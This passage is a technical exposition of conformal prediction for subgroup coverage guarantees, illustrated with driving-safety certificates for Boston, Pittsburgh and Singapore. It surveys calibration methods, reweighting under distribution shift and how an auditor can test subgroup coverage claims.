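An earlier method, from *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Jung et al., 2022), fits the regression on the calibration drives alone and applies the same coefficients to every new drive. This is simpler to deploy, but the coefficients adapt to the calibration scores and not to the new drive's score, so the thresholds tend to be too small. In simulations by Gibbs and colleagues, coverage fell noticeably short of its target when the number of coefficients was 5% to 10% of the number of calibration units. With 150 drives, that is about 8 to 15 groups.

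Gibbs and colleagues' guarantee holds on average over calibration draws, while Jung's is calibration-conditional. Under Jung's guarantee, coverage may miss the target by an error that shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving the error takes about 16 times as much data.

*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, 2025) improves this to a square root, so halving the error takes about four times as much data. It also fits one regression for all new items and allows groups that depend on the outcome. An issuer could list both night drives and close calls (drives with a realized margin below 1 m) as groups. The name refers to Kandinsky's paintings of overlapping circles, in contrast to Mondrian's rectangles.

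Suppose the coefficients are 0.5 m for all drives, 1 m for night drives and 1.5 m for close calls, meaning margins below 1 m (invented figures), and a night drive has a predicted margin of 3 m. For possible margins of 1 m or more, the threshold is 1.5 m, so those from 1.5 m upward stay in the set. For margins below 1 m, the threshold is 3 m, so those from zero up to 1 m also stay in the set. The certificate is therefore 0 m. If the predicted margin is 4 m instead, no close call stays in the set, and the certificate rises to 2.5 m.

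Bairaktari and colleagues also handle groups whose membership is not recorded at prediction time. They replace the yes-or-no label with the probability that the item belongs to the group. The theorem assumes that these probabilities are known exactly, but the experiments use estimates.

With probability at least 1 − delta, and for alpha of at most 0.5, coverage in every listed group is within

(1/pi) · [C·√(K/n) + K/n + (1 − alpha)·√(2 ln(4/delta)/n)]

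of its target, where C is an unspecified constant. For alpha = 0.10, delta = 0.05 and a group share of 20%, the last term alone stays above 5 percentage points until the calibration set has about 71,000 units. The formula therefore can't support a certificate based on a few hundred drives. Bairaktari and colleagues also describe a version that includes the new item in the fit. Its averaged error shrinks like K/n, but it may need a separate regression for every possible outcome.

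Their experiments indicate how much data the single regression needs in practice. One task was to detect toxic online comments, with 16 overlapping groups based on the demographic attributes mentioned and on whether the comment was toxic. The method's coverage was closest to the target once groups averaged more than 500 calibration comments. At 250 per group, separate thresholds for toxic and non-toxic comments did better. In a second task, predicting incomes in up to 31 US states with 4,000 calibration records per state, the method came closer to the target than either the largest-threshold method or pooled calibration.

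### Many small classes

Groups that don't overlap can also be small, as when a classifier must recognise 1,000 classes with only a few calibration examples of each. *Class conditional conformal prediction for multiple inputs by p-value aggregation* (2025) points out that a class with too few examples for a finite threshold appears in every prediction set. If 300 of the 1,000 classes have fewer than nine examples, every set at alpha = 0.10 lists at least 300 labels. Coverage is still unsteady for classes just above the minimum, a problem that *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference with Many Classes* (2026) also describes.

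*Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) groups classes with similar score distributions and computes one threshold per cluster. On four image datasets with up to 1,000 classes, this method typically outperformed existing methods on both coverage within classes and prediction set size.

Suppose an issuer has 20 scenario classes with ten calibration drives each. With separate thresholds at alpha = 0.10, the standard deviation of a class's coverage over calibration draws is 8.3 percentage points. If each cluster of five classes shares one threshold, 50 drives determine that threshold, and the standard deviation of the cluster's coverage is 4.1 points.

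An issuer that clusters classes gives up the guarantee for each class. If separate data determine the clusters, each cluster is a fixed group and has at least 90% coverage on average, but the classes in it may not. A class has at least 85% coverage if its coverage is within 5 percentage points of its cluster's at every threshold, but a handful of drives is too little data to verify this.

Forming the clusters also uses up data. If half of each class's ten drives go into clustering, the clusters are based on only five scores per class. A class whose scores exceed 2 m in a quarter of drives has a 24% chance of showing no such score among five, so it can easily end up in a cluster of easy classes. Clustering on the calibration scores would save data, but it would again create the problem of choosing groups after seeing the results.

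### Groups found in the data

The issuer may also not know which groups matter. *Posterior Conformal Prediction* (Zhang and Candès, 2026) looks for hidden types of items with similar errors. Two drives can look different and still be of the same type, as long as their scores follow similar distributions. The method gives each drive a probability of belonging to each type, such as 80% easy and 20% hard.

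1. Draw m types at random from the new drive's probabilities and count how often each one comes up.
2. Weight every drive, including the new one, by how likely its own probabilities were to produce those counts.
3. Take the weighted 90% quantile of the scores as the threshold, with the new drive's score set to infinity.

Suppose ten draws give eight "easy" and two "hard". A calibration drive with probabilities of 80% easy and 20% hard then gets about seven times the weight of one with 50% and 50%, and about 4,000 times the weight of one with 20% and 80%. The random draws are necessary because the exact probabilities might be unique to the new drive, and conditioning on them would then run into the impossibility of pointwise coverage again. If so few calibration drives resemble the new one that the new drive's share of the total weight exceeds alpha, the threshold is infinite.

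Coverage is at least 1 − alpha given the counts, even if the types describe the errors poorly. To keep the new drive exchangeable with the others, the method has to relearn the types for each possible outcome. Zhang and Candès provide a fast algorithm for this. But the guarantee is hard to explain to a passenger, because it applies to drives with a similar random draw rather than to night drives or drives in Singapore. The guarantee approaches pointwise coverage only if a modest number of types describes the errors well.

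Zhang and Candès tested their method on community crime rates with 99 features. The target coverage was 90%, and they searched for the slice of the feature space where coverage was worst. Pooled calibration covered about 80% there. Their method came close to 90%, as did the regression of Gibbs and colleagues and a method based on nearby points, but only Zhang and Candès's method kept its intervals about as short as the pooled ones. On news popularity data, the regression had shorter intervals than their method but slightly lower coverage in the worst slice.

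They also found that, in data on the use of medical services, setting a separate threshold using only women's data gave lower coverage than pooled calibration for women whose other characteristics were more typical of men. People with those characteristics make up a smaller share of women than of the whole population, so they have less influence on the threshold. Giving more weight to women with similar characteristics is meant to restore coverage for the affected women while keeping the guarantee for women as a whole.

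### Choosing a method

The choice depends on whether the groups overlap and on how many calibration units each has. The minimum sizes here are for alpha = 0.10.

| Groups and data | Method | What the issuer can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Every group or combination of interest has at least 9 units, or 29 for a calibration-conditional guarantee with delta = 0.05 | Separate thresholds | Coverage in each group or combination |
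| The groups overlap and each has at least 9 units, but their combinations don't | Joint regression that includes the new unit | Coverage in each listed group, but not in their combinations |
| The groups don't overlap, and many have fewer than 9 units | Clustering on separate data | Coverage in each cluster, but not in each group |

These are minimums for a finite threshold. The regression's excess coverage stays at about 5 points if the smallest group has 20 units for each group on the list, which means 100 units when the list has five groups. If the issuer wants one fixed set of coefficients for all new drives, several hundred units per group is more realistic. The largest-threshold method is a reasonable substitute for the regression when the list is short and a simple proof matters more than a small correction.

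With 150 sessions, an issuer could list the three cities, night drives and junctions as subgroups, and use the regression to claim 90% coverage in each. Only 30 of the sessions would be at night, so the corrections might be larger than necessary. Claiming 90% coverage for night drives at Singapore junctions would take at least nine such drives, and collecting nine by random sampling would take about 540 sessions. Recording these drives deliberately would take fewer sessions, and a separate threshold only requires them to be exchangeable with future drives of the same kind.

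## Deploying where the mix changes or a subgroup is new

An operator with a certificate calibrated in Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore may later move cars between those cities, expand to a fourth, or find that traffic in Singapore has changed. Moving cars causes the least trouble, because the calibration scores still describe each city. Expanding to a fourth city requires an assumption about cities that data from only three can't support. If traffic in Singapore changes, the operator usually needs to collect new drives there.

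### The same cities in new proportions

Thresholds set separately for each city need no adjustment, because their guarantees hold for any mix of the three cities, even one that changes daily. A single pooled threshold depends on the mix, and *group-weighted conformal prediction* recomputes it when the mix changes.

*Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (Bhattacharyya and Barber, 2024) gives each calibration score from city k the weight pi_k/n_k, where pi_k is the city's share of the deployment and n_k is its number of calibration drives. The threshold is the smallest score for which the weights of all scores at or below it sum to at least 1 − alpha.

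Suppose each city has 50 calibration drives, and Singapore will supply 60% of future drives and the other cities 20% each. A Singapore score then has weight 0.60/50 = 1.2%, and any other score has weight 0.20/50 = 0.4%. With invented scores, some candidate thresholds look like this:

| Threshold | Singapore scores above it | Other scores above it | Total weight above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 m | 4 | 1 | 5.2% |
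| 2.2 m | 6 | 2 | 8.0% |
| 2.0 m | 7 | 2 | 9.2% |
| 1.8 m | 8 | 2 | 10.4% |
| 1.4 m | 10 | 4 | 13.6% |

Ordinary calibration at alpha = 0.10 picks the 15th largest of the 150 scores, which is 1.4 m. In the new mix, that threshold would fail in about 13.6% of drives. The weighted threshold is 2.0 m, because the next lower score leaves more than 10% of the weight above it.

For independent drives whose score distribution within each city stays the same, Bhattacharyya and Barber prove that coverage is at least

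1 − alpha − max over k of (pi_k/n_k).

Here that is 88.8%. An issuer who needs 90% coverage can set the method's miscoverage level to 8.8% instead of 10%, which raises the threshold to 2.2 m.

The correction comes from swapping a new drive in city k with one of that city's n_k calibration drives, which is allowed because the drives are exchangeable. Each swap replaces one score of weight pi_k/n_k, so it can shift the threshold by at most that much weight.

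One thinly sampled city can therefore weaken the overall guarantee. Bhattacharyya and Barber construct a case that amounts to five equally common cities with a target of 80%. Three are easy, one is hard, and one of intermediate difficulty has a single calibration drive, whose score becomes the threshold. Coverage is then only 70%. They expect such cases to be rare and think the typical loss of coverage depends more on the average group size than on the smallest.

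The method requires the new shares, but the issuer can estimate them from m recent drives without knowing their outcomes. Estimating the shares lowers the guaranteed coverage by a further 1/(m + 1), or half a percentage point for 199 drives. The car doesn't have to identify its own group, because every drive gets the same threshold. That could help with fog, which Taylor and colleagues couldn't reliably recognise from the camera image. An operator who knows what share of drives will be foggy can weight the calibration images accordingly.

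The result is still an average over the new mix. Seven of Singapore's 50 calibration scores are above the 2.0 m threshold, so the bound would fail in about 14% of drives there and 2% elsewhere. A threshold set for Singapore alone would be 2.9 m. When every city has enough data, separate thresholds give a stronger guarantee and can be computed without the shares.

Weighting is more useful when there are many small groups. With 200 equally common districts and three calibration drives in each, no district has the nine drives needed for its own finite threshold at alpha = 0.10, but the weighted threshold guarantees coverage within 0.17 percentage points of the target across all the districts together. An older bound for weighted conformal methods is much looser. Its loss scales as √(K/n) for K groups and n calibration units, so more data don't reduce it if the number of groups grows in proportion.

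### A city absent from calibration

If a city has no calibration drives, the weighted method treats all its scores as infinite. Suppose a fourth city like this supplies 8% of drives. A 90% guarantee allows 10% error, which leaves two percentage points for the other three cities, so the threshold has to cover 0.90/0.92 = 97.8% of their weight. The guarantee is valid for the whole deployment, but the bound could fail on every drive in the new city.

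Once the new city's share exceeds 10%, the threshold is infinite. Bhattacharyya and Barber prove that no method can avoid this without further assumptions, because the calibration data would look the same wherever outcomes in the new city lay.

The issuer can make a claim about the new city itself only by treating cities as the exchangeable units. At alpha = 0.10, this requires at least nine calibrated cities, so three are not enough. Each city's score could be the correction needed for 90% coverage on its drives. With nine cities and many drives in each, the largest of the nine corrections has at least a 90% chance of being enough for a tenth city.

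*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) proves a different guarantee, which covers one drive from a new city. It assumes *hierarchical exchangeability*, meaning that the cities are exchangeable with one another and so are the drives within each city.

1. Give each calibrated city a weight of 1/(K + 1), and divide it equally among that city's drives.
2. Put the remaining 1/(K + 1) on an infinite score, which stands in for the new city.
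3. Take the smallest score at which the accumulated weight reaches 1 − alpha.

If the new city's scores were known, they could replace the infinite score. The new drive would be equally likely to come from any of the K + 1 cities, and equally likely to be any of the drives within its city, so its score would exceed the threshold with probability at most alpha. Using an infinite score instead can only raise the threshold.

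The number of cities limits what the method can do, however many drives each one has. At alpha = 0.10:

| Calibrated cities | Weight on the infinite score | Share of calibration drives that may exceed the threshold, averaged over cities |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | No finite threshold |
| 9 | 10% | 0% |
| 19 | 5% | 5.3% |
| 49 | 2% | 8.2% |
| 99 | 1% | 9.1% |

With nine cities, the correction is the largest score of any drive in any of them, so a single bad drive can determine it.

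The guarantee suits a passenger who takes one drive in a randomly chosen new city. It is less useful to an operator who launches in one city and makes 10,000 drives there, because coverage could be 100% in nine cities out of ten and zero in the tenth. That operator needs the guarantee to apply to a score for the whole city.

Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018) studied the problem earlier in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, with repeated measurements on patients as an example. Their simplest valid method draws one observation at random from each group and applies ordinary conformal prediction to those draws. This leaves most of the data unused, and the result changes with the random draw. At alpha = 0.10, two-sided intervals need 19 groups, while a one-sided bound like the driving certificate would need nine.

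Repeating the draw many times and combining the results makes the answer more stable, but lowers the proven coverage to 1 − 2·alpha. Dunn and colleagues found that actual coverage stayed close to 1 − alpha in practice. An issuer who wants proven coverage of 90% would have to run the method at alpha = 0.05, which requires at least 40 groups for a two-sided interval.

They also pool the groups' score distributions with equal weights, without adding an infinite score. This always gives a finite threshold, even from one group, but the guarantee for a new group holds only in the limit of many groups. An issuer could easily misuse this method. For three equally common cities, the pooled threshold is the same as the group-weighted one, which has a finite-sample guarantee for new drives in those cities but not for drives in a fourth.

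The assumption that cities are exchangeable is also doubtful when a company chooses where to launch. If it starts in places with wide roads and little rain, later cities will tend to be harder than the calibrated ones. The issuer can avoid this problem by recording nine drives in the new city, which is enough to give that city its own finite threshold at alpha = 0.10. It then only has to assume that those drives are exchangeable with later drives there, which is much easier to defend than assuming that cities are exchangeable. Recording nine drives is also much cheaper than calibrating six more cities.

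### Random and grouped splits of the same data

A random split puts every group in both the calibration and test data, so it can't show what happens when a new group arrives. Zhou and Wang simulated six groups whose overall error rates ranged from 5% to 45%, and whose risk scores differed in their general level and in how well they separated safe items from unsafe ones. They compared a random split of this data with a grouped split, which calibrated the gate on three groups and tested it on the other three.

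The gate had to keep the error rate among accepted items within a budget, with 90% confidence. The table shows how often the error rate exceeded the budget in 100 trials under the exact binomial bound and under a bound based on betting arguments, both corrected for the search over cutoffs.

| Bound | Budget | Random split | Grouped split | Grouped split, strictest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
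| Exact binomial | 5% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Exact binomial | 10% | 0% | 27% | 1% |
| Exact binomial | 20% | 1% | 30% | 7% |
| Betting | 10% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Betting | 20% | 1% | 29% | 3% |

Across all budgets, the two bounds failed in at most 1% of random splits and in 9% to 30% of grouped ones. At a 5% budget, the failure rates are compatible with the permitted rate of 10%. At a 10% budget, the exact bound failed in 27% of grouped splits (95% confidence interval 19% to 37%), which is clearly too high. The bounds and the data were the same in both kinds of split, so the lack of exchangeability in the grouped splits must have caused the failures.

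At a 10% budget with the exact bound, the acceptance rate was 64% in random splits and 62% in grouped ones, so an operator who watched only that rate would hardly have noticed the difference.

Zhou and Wang then held out real groups, using a detector of AI-generated images. They calibrated on real photographs and images from four generators, then tested on real photographs and images from three others. At a 20% budget, the exact bound failed in 6% of these splits, within the permitted 10%. But failures depended almost entirely on which generators were missing from calibration. VQDM, ADM and Stable Diffusion 1.5 were the hardest. The gate exceeded its budget in no runs with at most one of them in the test set, 21% of runs with two, and all runs with three. Only one of the 35 ways to choose the test generators includes all three, so an average over random choices gives this worst case little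 weight.

Valves caused the failures in the detector of abnormal machine sounds. For three of the four scoring methods, failure rates at a 40% budget rose from at most 2% in random splits to between 18% and 26% in grouped splits. With the method that Zhou and Wang examined more closely, the gate went over budget in 63% of runs that had valves in the test set and in none of the others.

The remedy was to compute a threshold for each calibration group and use the strictest one everywhere. This brought the failure rates back within the 10% budget, but the acceptance rate with the exact bound fell from 62% to 2%. At a 20% budget it fell from 90% to 28%, and for the image detector at a 40% budget it fell from 70% to 3%.

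The loss is so large partly because each group has only 200 calibration items. After correcting for the search and for three groups, the exact bound requires 83 accepted items without an error to certify a 10% budget, and the hardest group rarely has that many. Even the strictest threshold gives no guarantee for an unseen group, which may be harder than all the calibrated ones. When the search for a cutoff was uncorrected, the strictest threshold still exceeded a 10% budget in 22% of trials.

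Chang and Ahmed's random split also cannot test how a threshold performs in a new city, since all three cities appear in both halves. Their separate corrections for each city show what leaving one out could do. With the single forecast, a threshold calibrated on only the Boston and Pittsburgh drives would lie between 0.15 m and 0.66 m, but the Singapore drives required 2.70 m. With CVaR over the worst 10% of forecasts, that threshold would lie between 0.03 m and 0.24 m, and Singapore required only 0.02 m. Leaving out Boston would cause a shortfall with CVaR, though a much smaller one, because Boston required 0.24 m and the other two cities required at most 0.03 m.

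### The same city after it has changed

Sometimes only the mix of driving conditions within a city changes. Suppose 10 of Singapore's 50 calibration drives took place in rain, and 60% of December's drives will. If December's rainy drives resemble the recorded rainy ones, and its dry drives the recorded dry ones, the issuer can reweight the scores by weather, giving each rainy score a weight of 6% and each dry score 1%.

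The guaranteed coverage can then be 6 percentage points below the target, because so few drives represent most of December. To guarantee 90%, the issuer has to run the method at alpha = 0.04. The correction must then be at least as large as the largest of the ten rainy scores.

Reweighting doesn't help if rainy drives themselves have changed, for example because new roadworks force cyclists into the car lane.

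In *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, Sharma and Dutta (2026) measured how badly this kind of change can affect individual groups. They tested vision-language models, which match images to text and can sort pictures into classes named in words. They calibrated prediction sets for 1,000 classes on photographs, with a 90% coverage target, then applied them to sketches of the same classes.

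Marginal coverage fell only to about 86% for each of the model families CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP. But coverage for the worst class was zero, and 10% to 12% of classes had coverage below 70%. With 50 sketches per class, almost no class with a true coverage of 90% would fall below 70% by chance.

Sharma and Dutta also report that 41% to 44% of classes had coverage below 90%. This is much weaker evidence, because even if every class had exactly 90% coverage, about 38% would still measure below 90% in samples of 50.

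Marginal coverage held up because the models classified many sketches correctly. The sets contained the true label for 97% to 99% of those sketches, but for only 65% to 75% of the misclassified ones. Classes that the models often misclassified therefore had low coverage, though the average did not show this.

Setting a separate threshold for each class from the photographs raised the worst class's coverage on new photographs from about 20% to between 52% and 55%, but left it at zero on sketches. The classes that needed high thresholds for photographs were mostly not the ones that needed them for sketches, with rank correlations of only 0.09 to 0.20.

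A class's accuracy, coverage and confidence on photographs were almost unrelated to its coverage on sketches, so they were little help in predicting which classes would fail. A class's accuracy on sketches was a good predictor. Sharma and Dutta tested these measures one at a time, so a combination of them might do better.

They compared several remedies for CLIP:

| Method | Data on sketches | Marginal coverage | Worst class | Labels per set |
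|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold from photographs | None | 86.2% | 0% | 26.7 |
| Class thresholds from photographs | None | 87.3% | 0% | 45.3 |
| Realigned scores (Conf-OT) | Unlabelled sketches | 89.8% | 0% | 27.9 |
| Class thresholds from sketches | Labelled sketches | 91.1% | 75% | 39.2 |

Conf-OT uses unlabelled sketches to realign the scores with those from the photographs. It nearly restored marginal coverage, so an issuer who checked only that number would conclude the problem was solved. Labelled sketches helped the worst class, but even 15 per class, or 15,000 in total, raised its coverage to only about 53%.

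The models date from 2021 to 2023, so newer ones may behave differently. Larger versions of the same models were more accurate on sketches, but in all of them at least 10% of classes still had coverage below 70%.

### What unlabelled data can identify

Unlabelled data from the new setting show the new mix of inputs, such as how often it rains or how many images are blurry. They don't show how scores are distributed within each true class, and class thresholds depend on that distribution. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no amount of unlabelled data can supply this information if the relation between inputs and labels may change freely.

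Their proof compares two worlds with identical inputs. Suppose a classifier labels road users, and 20% of its new images are blurry. In both worlds, clear images of cyclists make up another 20% and get low scores, so a low threshold covers them. None of the blurry images show cyclists in the first world, but all of them do in the second, and those cyclists have high scores.

To reach 90% coverage of cyclists in the second world, a rule has to include "cyclist" in at least 80% of its sets for blurry images. The unlabelled images look the same in both worlds, so a rule that is safe in both has to do this in the first world too, where that label is always wrong for blurry images. This adds an average of 0.16 unnecessary labels per image. A rule can always stay safe by listing more labels, but the unlabelled images can't be used to tell which ones are unnecessary.

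Assuming that something stayed the same can rule out one of the worlds. If the relation between inputs and labels is unchanged, the issuer can reweight the old data to match the new inputs. If only the class frequencies changed, the old class thresholds remain valid, just as city thresholds do when the mix of cities changes. The unlabelled data can't confirm either assumption.

Han and colleagues also tested old class thresholds on real changes. Each entry shows the change from using one shared threshold to using a separate threshold for each class, all calibrated on the old data with a 90% target.

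| Change | Marginal coverage | Average coverage in the weakest tenth of classes | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human actions, performed by new people | 88.1% → 88.1% | 73.5% → 81.0% | 3.85 → 4.74 |
| Corrupted images | 83.8% → 82.4% | 56.4% → 70.6% | 2.56 → 3.61 |
| Sketches to photographs | 97.2% → 94.5% | 86.9% → 78.0% | 4.88 → 13.93 |
| Human actions, in a dataset from another sensor | 50.1% → 49.4% | 0.0% → 0.1% | 0.72 → 0.75 |

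Class thresholds helped with new people and corrupted images. They made things worse when the data changed from sketches to photographs, and made almost no difference with the other sensor. The old thresholds alone were not enough to predict which of these would happen.

### Collecting new labels

The reliable remedy is to label some data from the new setting and recalibrate. Han and colleagues set each class's threshold with the binomial formula for calibration-conditional guarantees, dividing delta among the classes. They use half of delta to guard against coverage that is too low and the other half to limit how far coverage can exceed the target. With 60 classes, alpha = 0.10 and delta = 0.05, each class needs at least 74 labeled examples for a finite threshold.

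Estimating thresholds precisely takes more labels. For K classes, the number of labels per class grows like (log K)/ε², where ε is the permitted error in the threshold, so halving the error takes four times as many labels. Han and colleagues prove that no method that fixes the number of labels per class in advance can improve on this rate in the worst case. If the labels come from a random stream, rare classes also require more draws. Collecting 74 labels for a class that makes up 1% of the stream takes about 7,400 draws on average.

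A small batch of new labels can also give worse coverage than a large stock of old ones. In the experiment with new people, ordinary class thresholds from 19 new labels per class gave 75.7% coverage in the weakest tenth of classes, compared with 79.3% for thresholds from the old data. The new labels gave better coverage only at about 42 per class. The stricter calibration-conditional thresholds produced sets 4.4 times as large as the ordinary ones at 79 labels per class and 2.25 times as large at 149.

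An issuer with too few labels to treat each class separately can use broader groups. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) uses labelled data from the new setting to estimate how likely the old model is to be right on each input. It then groups inputs by this estimate and aims for the promised coverage in each group. Finer groups bring the guarantee closer to individual inputs but leave fewer labels in each group. A class can still have poor coverage if its members are spread over several groups.

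New labels are easier to get for driving than for images because no annotator is needed. Four seconds after planning, the car has recorded the traffic the issuer needs to compute the realized margin. For Singapore in December, nine new sessions are enough for a finite correction at alpha = 0.10, and 29 are enough for one with 95% confidence in the calibration set actually drawn. The issuer can keep the forecast trained on older drives, since only the threshold has to come from new ones. But the recording has to include every road user nearby. If rain hides a cyclist from both the forecast and the recording, the session's score will be too low, and recalibrating on such sessions won't correct the error.

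## Checking a subgroup claim and stating it correctly

An issuer who recalibrates for Singapore can claim 90% coverage there, but someone still has to check the claim on sessions that were not used to set the threshold. The auditor should make the choices that affect the result, such as which groups to report, before seeing the data, because they are easy to skew afterward.

### The audit in order

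1. Write down the claim before opening the test data. This includes the population and its eligibility filter, the unit, the groups, the acceptance rule, alpha and what counts as an error.
2. Keep calibration and test units apart. No session may appear in both sets, and if the unit is a day, all of that day's sessions go to the same side.
3. Run the frozen system on the test units and count errors over the denominator that the claim names.
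4. Attach an exact binomial interval, such as Clopper-Pearson, to every rate. This requires independent test units.
5. Correct for the number of groups examined, including any that the published results leave out. For three groups and 95% confidence overall, each interval needs a confidence level of 98.3%.
6. Repeat the exercise on random splits of the data as a control.

Rafe and Das followed the first step closely in their study of crash injuries. They fixed their groups of drivers using only training data, before looking at any calibration outcome, and set a minimum group size in advance. Any group smaller than the minimum would merge into a broader one and lose its separate guarantee.

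The third step can change the result of the audit. In an invented example, Singapore has 100 test sessions, the gate certifies 60 of them, and 3 of those 60 are unsafe. If the claim is that at most 10% of Singapore sessions are both certified and unsafe, the observed rate is 3/100 and its one-sided 95% upper limit is 7.6%, so the data support the claim. If the claim is that at most 10% of certified Singapore sessions are unsafe, the rate is 3/60 and the upper limit is 12.4%, so the data are not enough to support it.

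The control distinguishes a real change in the data from a software error. Random splits make the units exchangeable by construction, so if a guarantee fails too often there, the code is probably wrong. Zhou and Wang ran this control on their certified gates, which went over budget in only 4 of 6,600 runs. They recommend that anyone reporting such a gate also state the type of bound, delta and how they split the data, and release the frozen scores so that others can repeat the audit. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests a similar check, which compares average coverage over many splits with the coverage theory predicts.

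### Three cities, three verdicts

Suppose an issuer calibrates thresholds on 50 sessions per city and claims 90% coverage in each city. An auditor collects 100 independent test sessions in each city. These counts are invented.

| City | Sessions in which the bound failed | Observed coverage | 95% interval | Interval corrected for three cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 8 | 92% | 84.8% to 96.5% | 83.1% to 97.1% |
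| Pittsburgh | 13 | 87% | 78.8% to 92.9% | 76.9% to 93.9% |
| Singapore | 22 | 78% | 68.6% to 85.7% | 66.5% to 87.1% |

Pittsburgh's coverage is below the target, but a threshold with exactly 90% coverage would fail in 13 or more of 100 sessions about 20% of the time. For Singapore, by contrast, a threshold with 90% coverage would produce 22 or more failures in only 0.03% of samples, and even the corrected interval lies entirely below 90%. The auditor can conclude that the threshold in use covers too few Singapore drives.

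That does not show that the issuer calibrated incorrectly. The guarantee is an average over calibration draws, so some draws can give a low threshold. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) gives the distribution of the test count when both the calibration set and the test set are random. With 50 calibration sessions, a valid procedure produces 22 or more failures in 100 about 2.4% of the time in any one city, and about 7% of the time in at least one of three cities. The Singapore count is therefore strong evidence against this threshold, but much weaker evidence against the method or its exchangeability assumption. In either case, an operator relying on the threshold should replace it.

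Boston's 92% doesn't confirm the claim either. To show coverage of at least 90% in a city, with 95% confidence across all three, the auditor could accept at most 3 failures in 100. A threshold with true coverage of 95% would pass that test only 26% of the time. The audit is also unlikely to detect a moderate shortfall. The corrected interval lies entirely below 90% only if there are at least 19 failures, and a city with true coverage of 85% has a 16% chance of producing that many.

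Larger samples make smaller shortfalls detectable. Rafe and Das tested seven injury models, each with one threshold pooled across groups. All seven had 90% coverage overall, but each had coverage of 86.8% or less for motorcyclists or unrestrained drivers. The smallest of the four calibration groups had 8,386 records. In a test group of that size, 86.8% would be almost ten standard errors below 90%. With a separate threshold for each group, coverage was between 89.8% and 90.7% for all 28 combinations of model and group.

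Groups with their own thresholds need auditing too. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) reports that, in predictions for Alzheimer's disease, pooled calibration under-covered 44% of high-risk subgroups, while calibrating each group separately within each fold of the data under-covered 71%. In one rare group, the separately calibrated interval shrank to as little as a fifth of the pooled width and under-covered the group.

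### Groups found by searching the test data

An auditor who searches many groups for the worst one can find low coverage by chance alone. Suppose 20 scenario classes all have exactly 90% coverage, and each is tested in 50 independent sessions. Any one class has a 2.5% chance of showing coverage of 80% or less, which means at least ten failures, but there is a 39% chance that at least one of the 20 will. If the auditor named a class in advance, ten failures are evidence at the 5% level that its coverage is below 90%. If the auditor picked the class after searching all 20, the same level requires 13 failures.

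Comparisons are harder to count when a computer searches the feature space. *Worst-slab coverage* is the lowest coverage found between any two parallel planes in that space. According to *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025), this search overstates violations when there is too little test data. The auditor can instead search one half of the test data for groups that seem to have low coverage and test only those groups on the other half.

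In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) bound the coverage of every group in a collection at once, so the auditor can pick groups from the collection after seeing the results. They use the *bootstrap*, which draws new samples from the audit data as if they were the population.

1. Compute the observed coverage of every group in the audit data.
2. Draw a new dataset of the same size from the audit data, with replacement, and compute every group's coverage again.
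3. For each group, take the amount by which the new coverage exceeds the observed one, and scale it for group size. Record the largest result over all groups.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and find the value that the recorded maximum stays below in 95% of repetitions.
5. Convert this value back into a margin for each group, and subtract it from the group's observed coverage to get a lower bound.

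The bootstrap uses the gap between resampled and observed coverage as a stand-in for the gap between observed and true coverage. If the largest scaled gap stays below the value from step 4, the lower bound holds for every group, including the one that looked most interesting. Scaling keeps the erratic coverage of tiny groups from dominating the maximum, so the margin for a group above a chosen minimum share shrinks roughly with the square root of its number of units. The bootstrap also accounts for the tendency of groups that share most of their sessions to have high or low coverage together, whereas the Bonferroni correction treats them as separate chances of error.

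One example used 90% prediction intervals for simulated data with a single feature between 0 and 5, and checked coverage on all 1,275 sub-intervals of the feature's range with endpoints at multiples of 0.1. With 95% confidence, no sub-interval of length 1 had coverage below 80.2%, and none of length 2 below 83.0%. The method also works for infinitely many groups if the collection of groups has finite VC dimension.

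The guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples, which matters for an audit of 150 driving sessions. In a simulation of conformal intervals, the bounds should all have held simultaneously in 90% of trials. They did so in 81.5% of trials with 100 data points and in 91% with 1,600. Even with 1,600 points, the method certified coverage above 90% for only about 6% of the sub-intervals whose true coverage exceeded that level. When a set's coverage is close to its target nearly everywhere, an auditor can usually certify only a figure below the target.

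Cherian and Candès use a weaker standard for flagging a group than for certifying one, because wrongly flagging a group does less harm than wrongly certifying it. Their flagging method limits the expected share of flags that are wrong. They applied it to COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend, using data on 6,781 people. The method flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25 for a false positive rate at least 5 percentage points above average.

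### Testing exchangeability itself

An auditor can also test the assumption behind the guarantee. In a *permutation test*, the auditor chooses a statistic in advance that should be large if exchangeability fails, computes it on the real data, and then computes it again on M random reorderings. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of reorderings with a statistic at least as large) / (M + 1).

If the units are exchangeable, this p-value is 5% or less with probability at most 5%. The test can detect only changes that affect the chosen statistic. For a comparison of July and December sessions, Angelopoulos and colleagues would allow either the difference in mean scores or the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. The difference in means can miss the change that matters most for a safety threshold, because large errors can become more common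 while the average stays the same.

The reordering also has to match the assumption being tested. To test exchangeability within Singapore, the auditor should shuffle only Singapore sessions. Shuffling sessions from all three cities together tests the pooled assumption, which the test may reject merely because the fleet has moved.

Even the right test has little power when the group is small. Suppose an auditor compares nine December sessions in Singapore with the 50 calibration sessions and counts how many of the nine have scores above the calibrated threshold. Under exchangeability, the probability of three or more is 6.4% and the probability of four or more is 1.4%, so the auditor needs at least four to reject exchangeability at the 5% level. If the rain has tripled the failure rate from 10% to 30%, the test will detect the change only 27% of the time.

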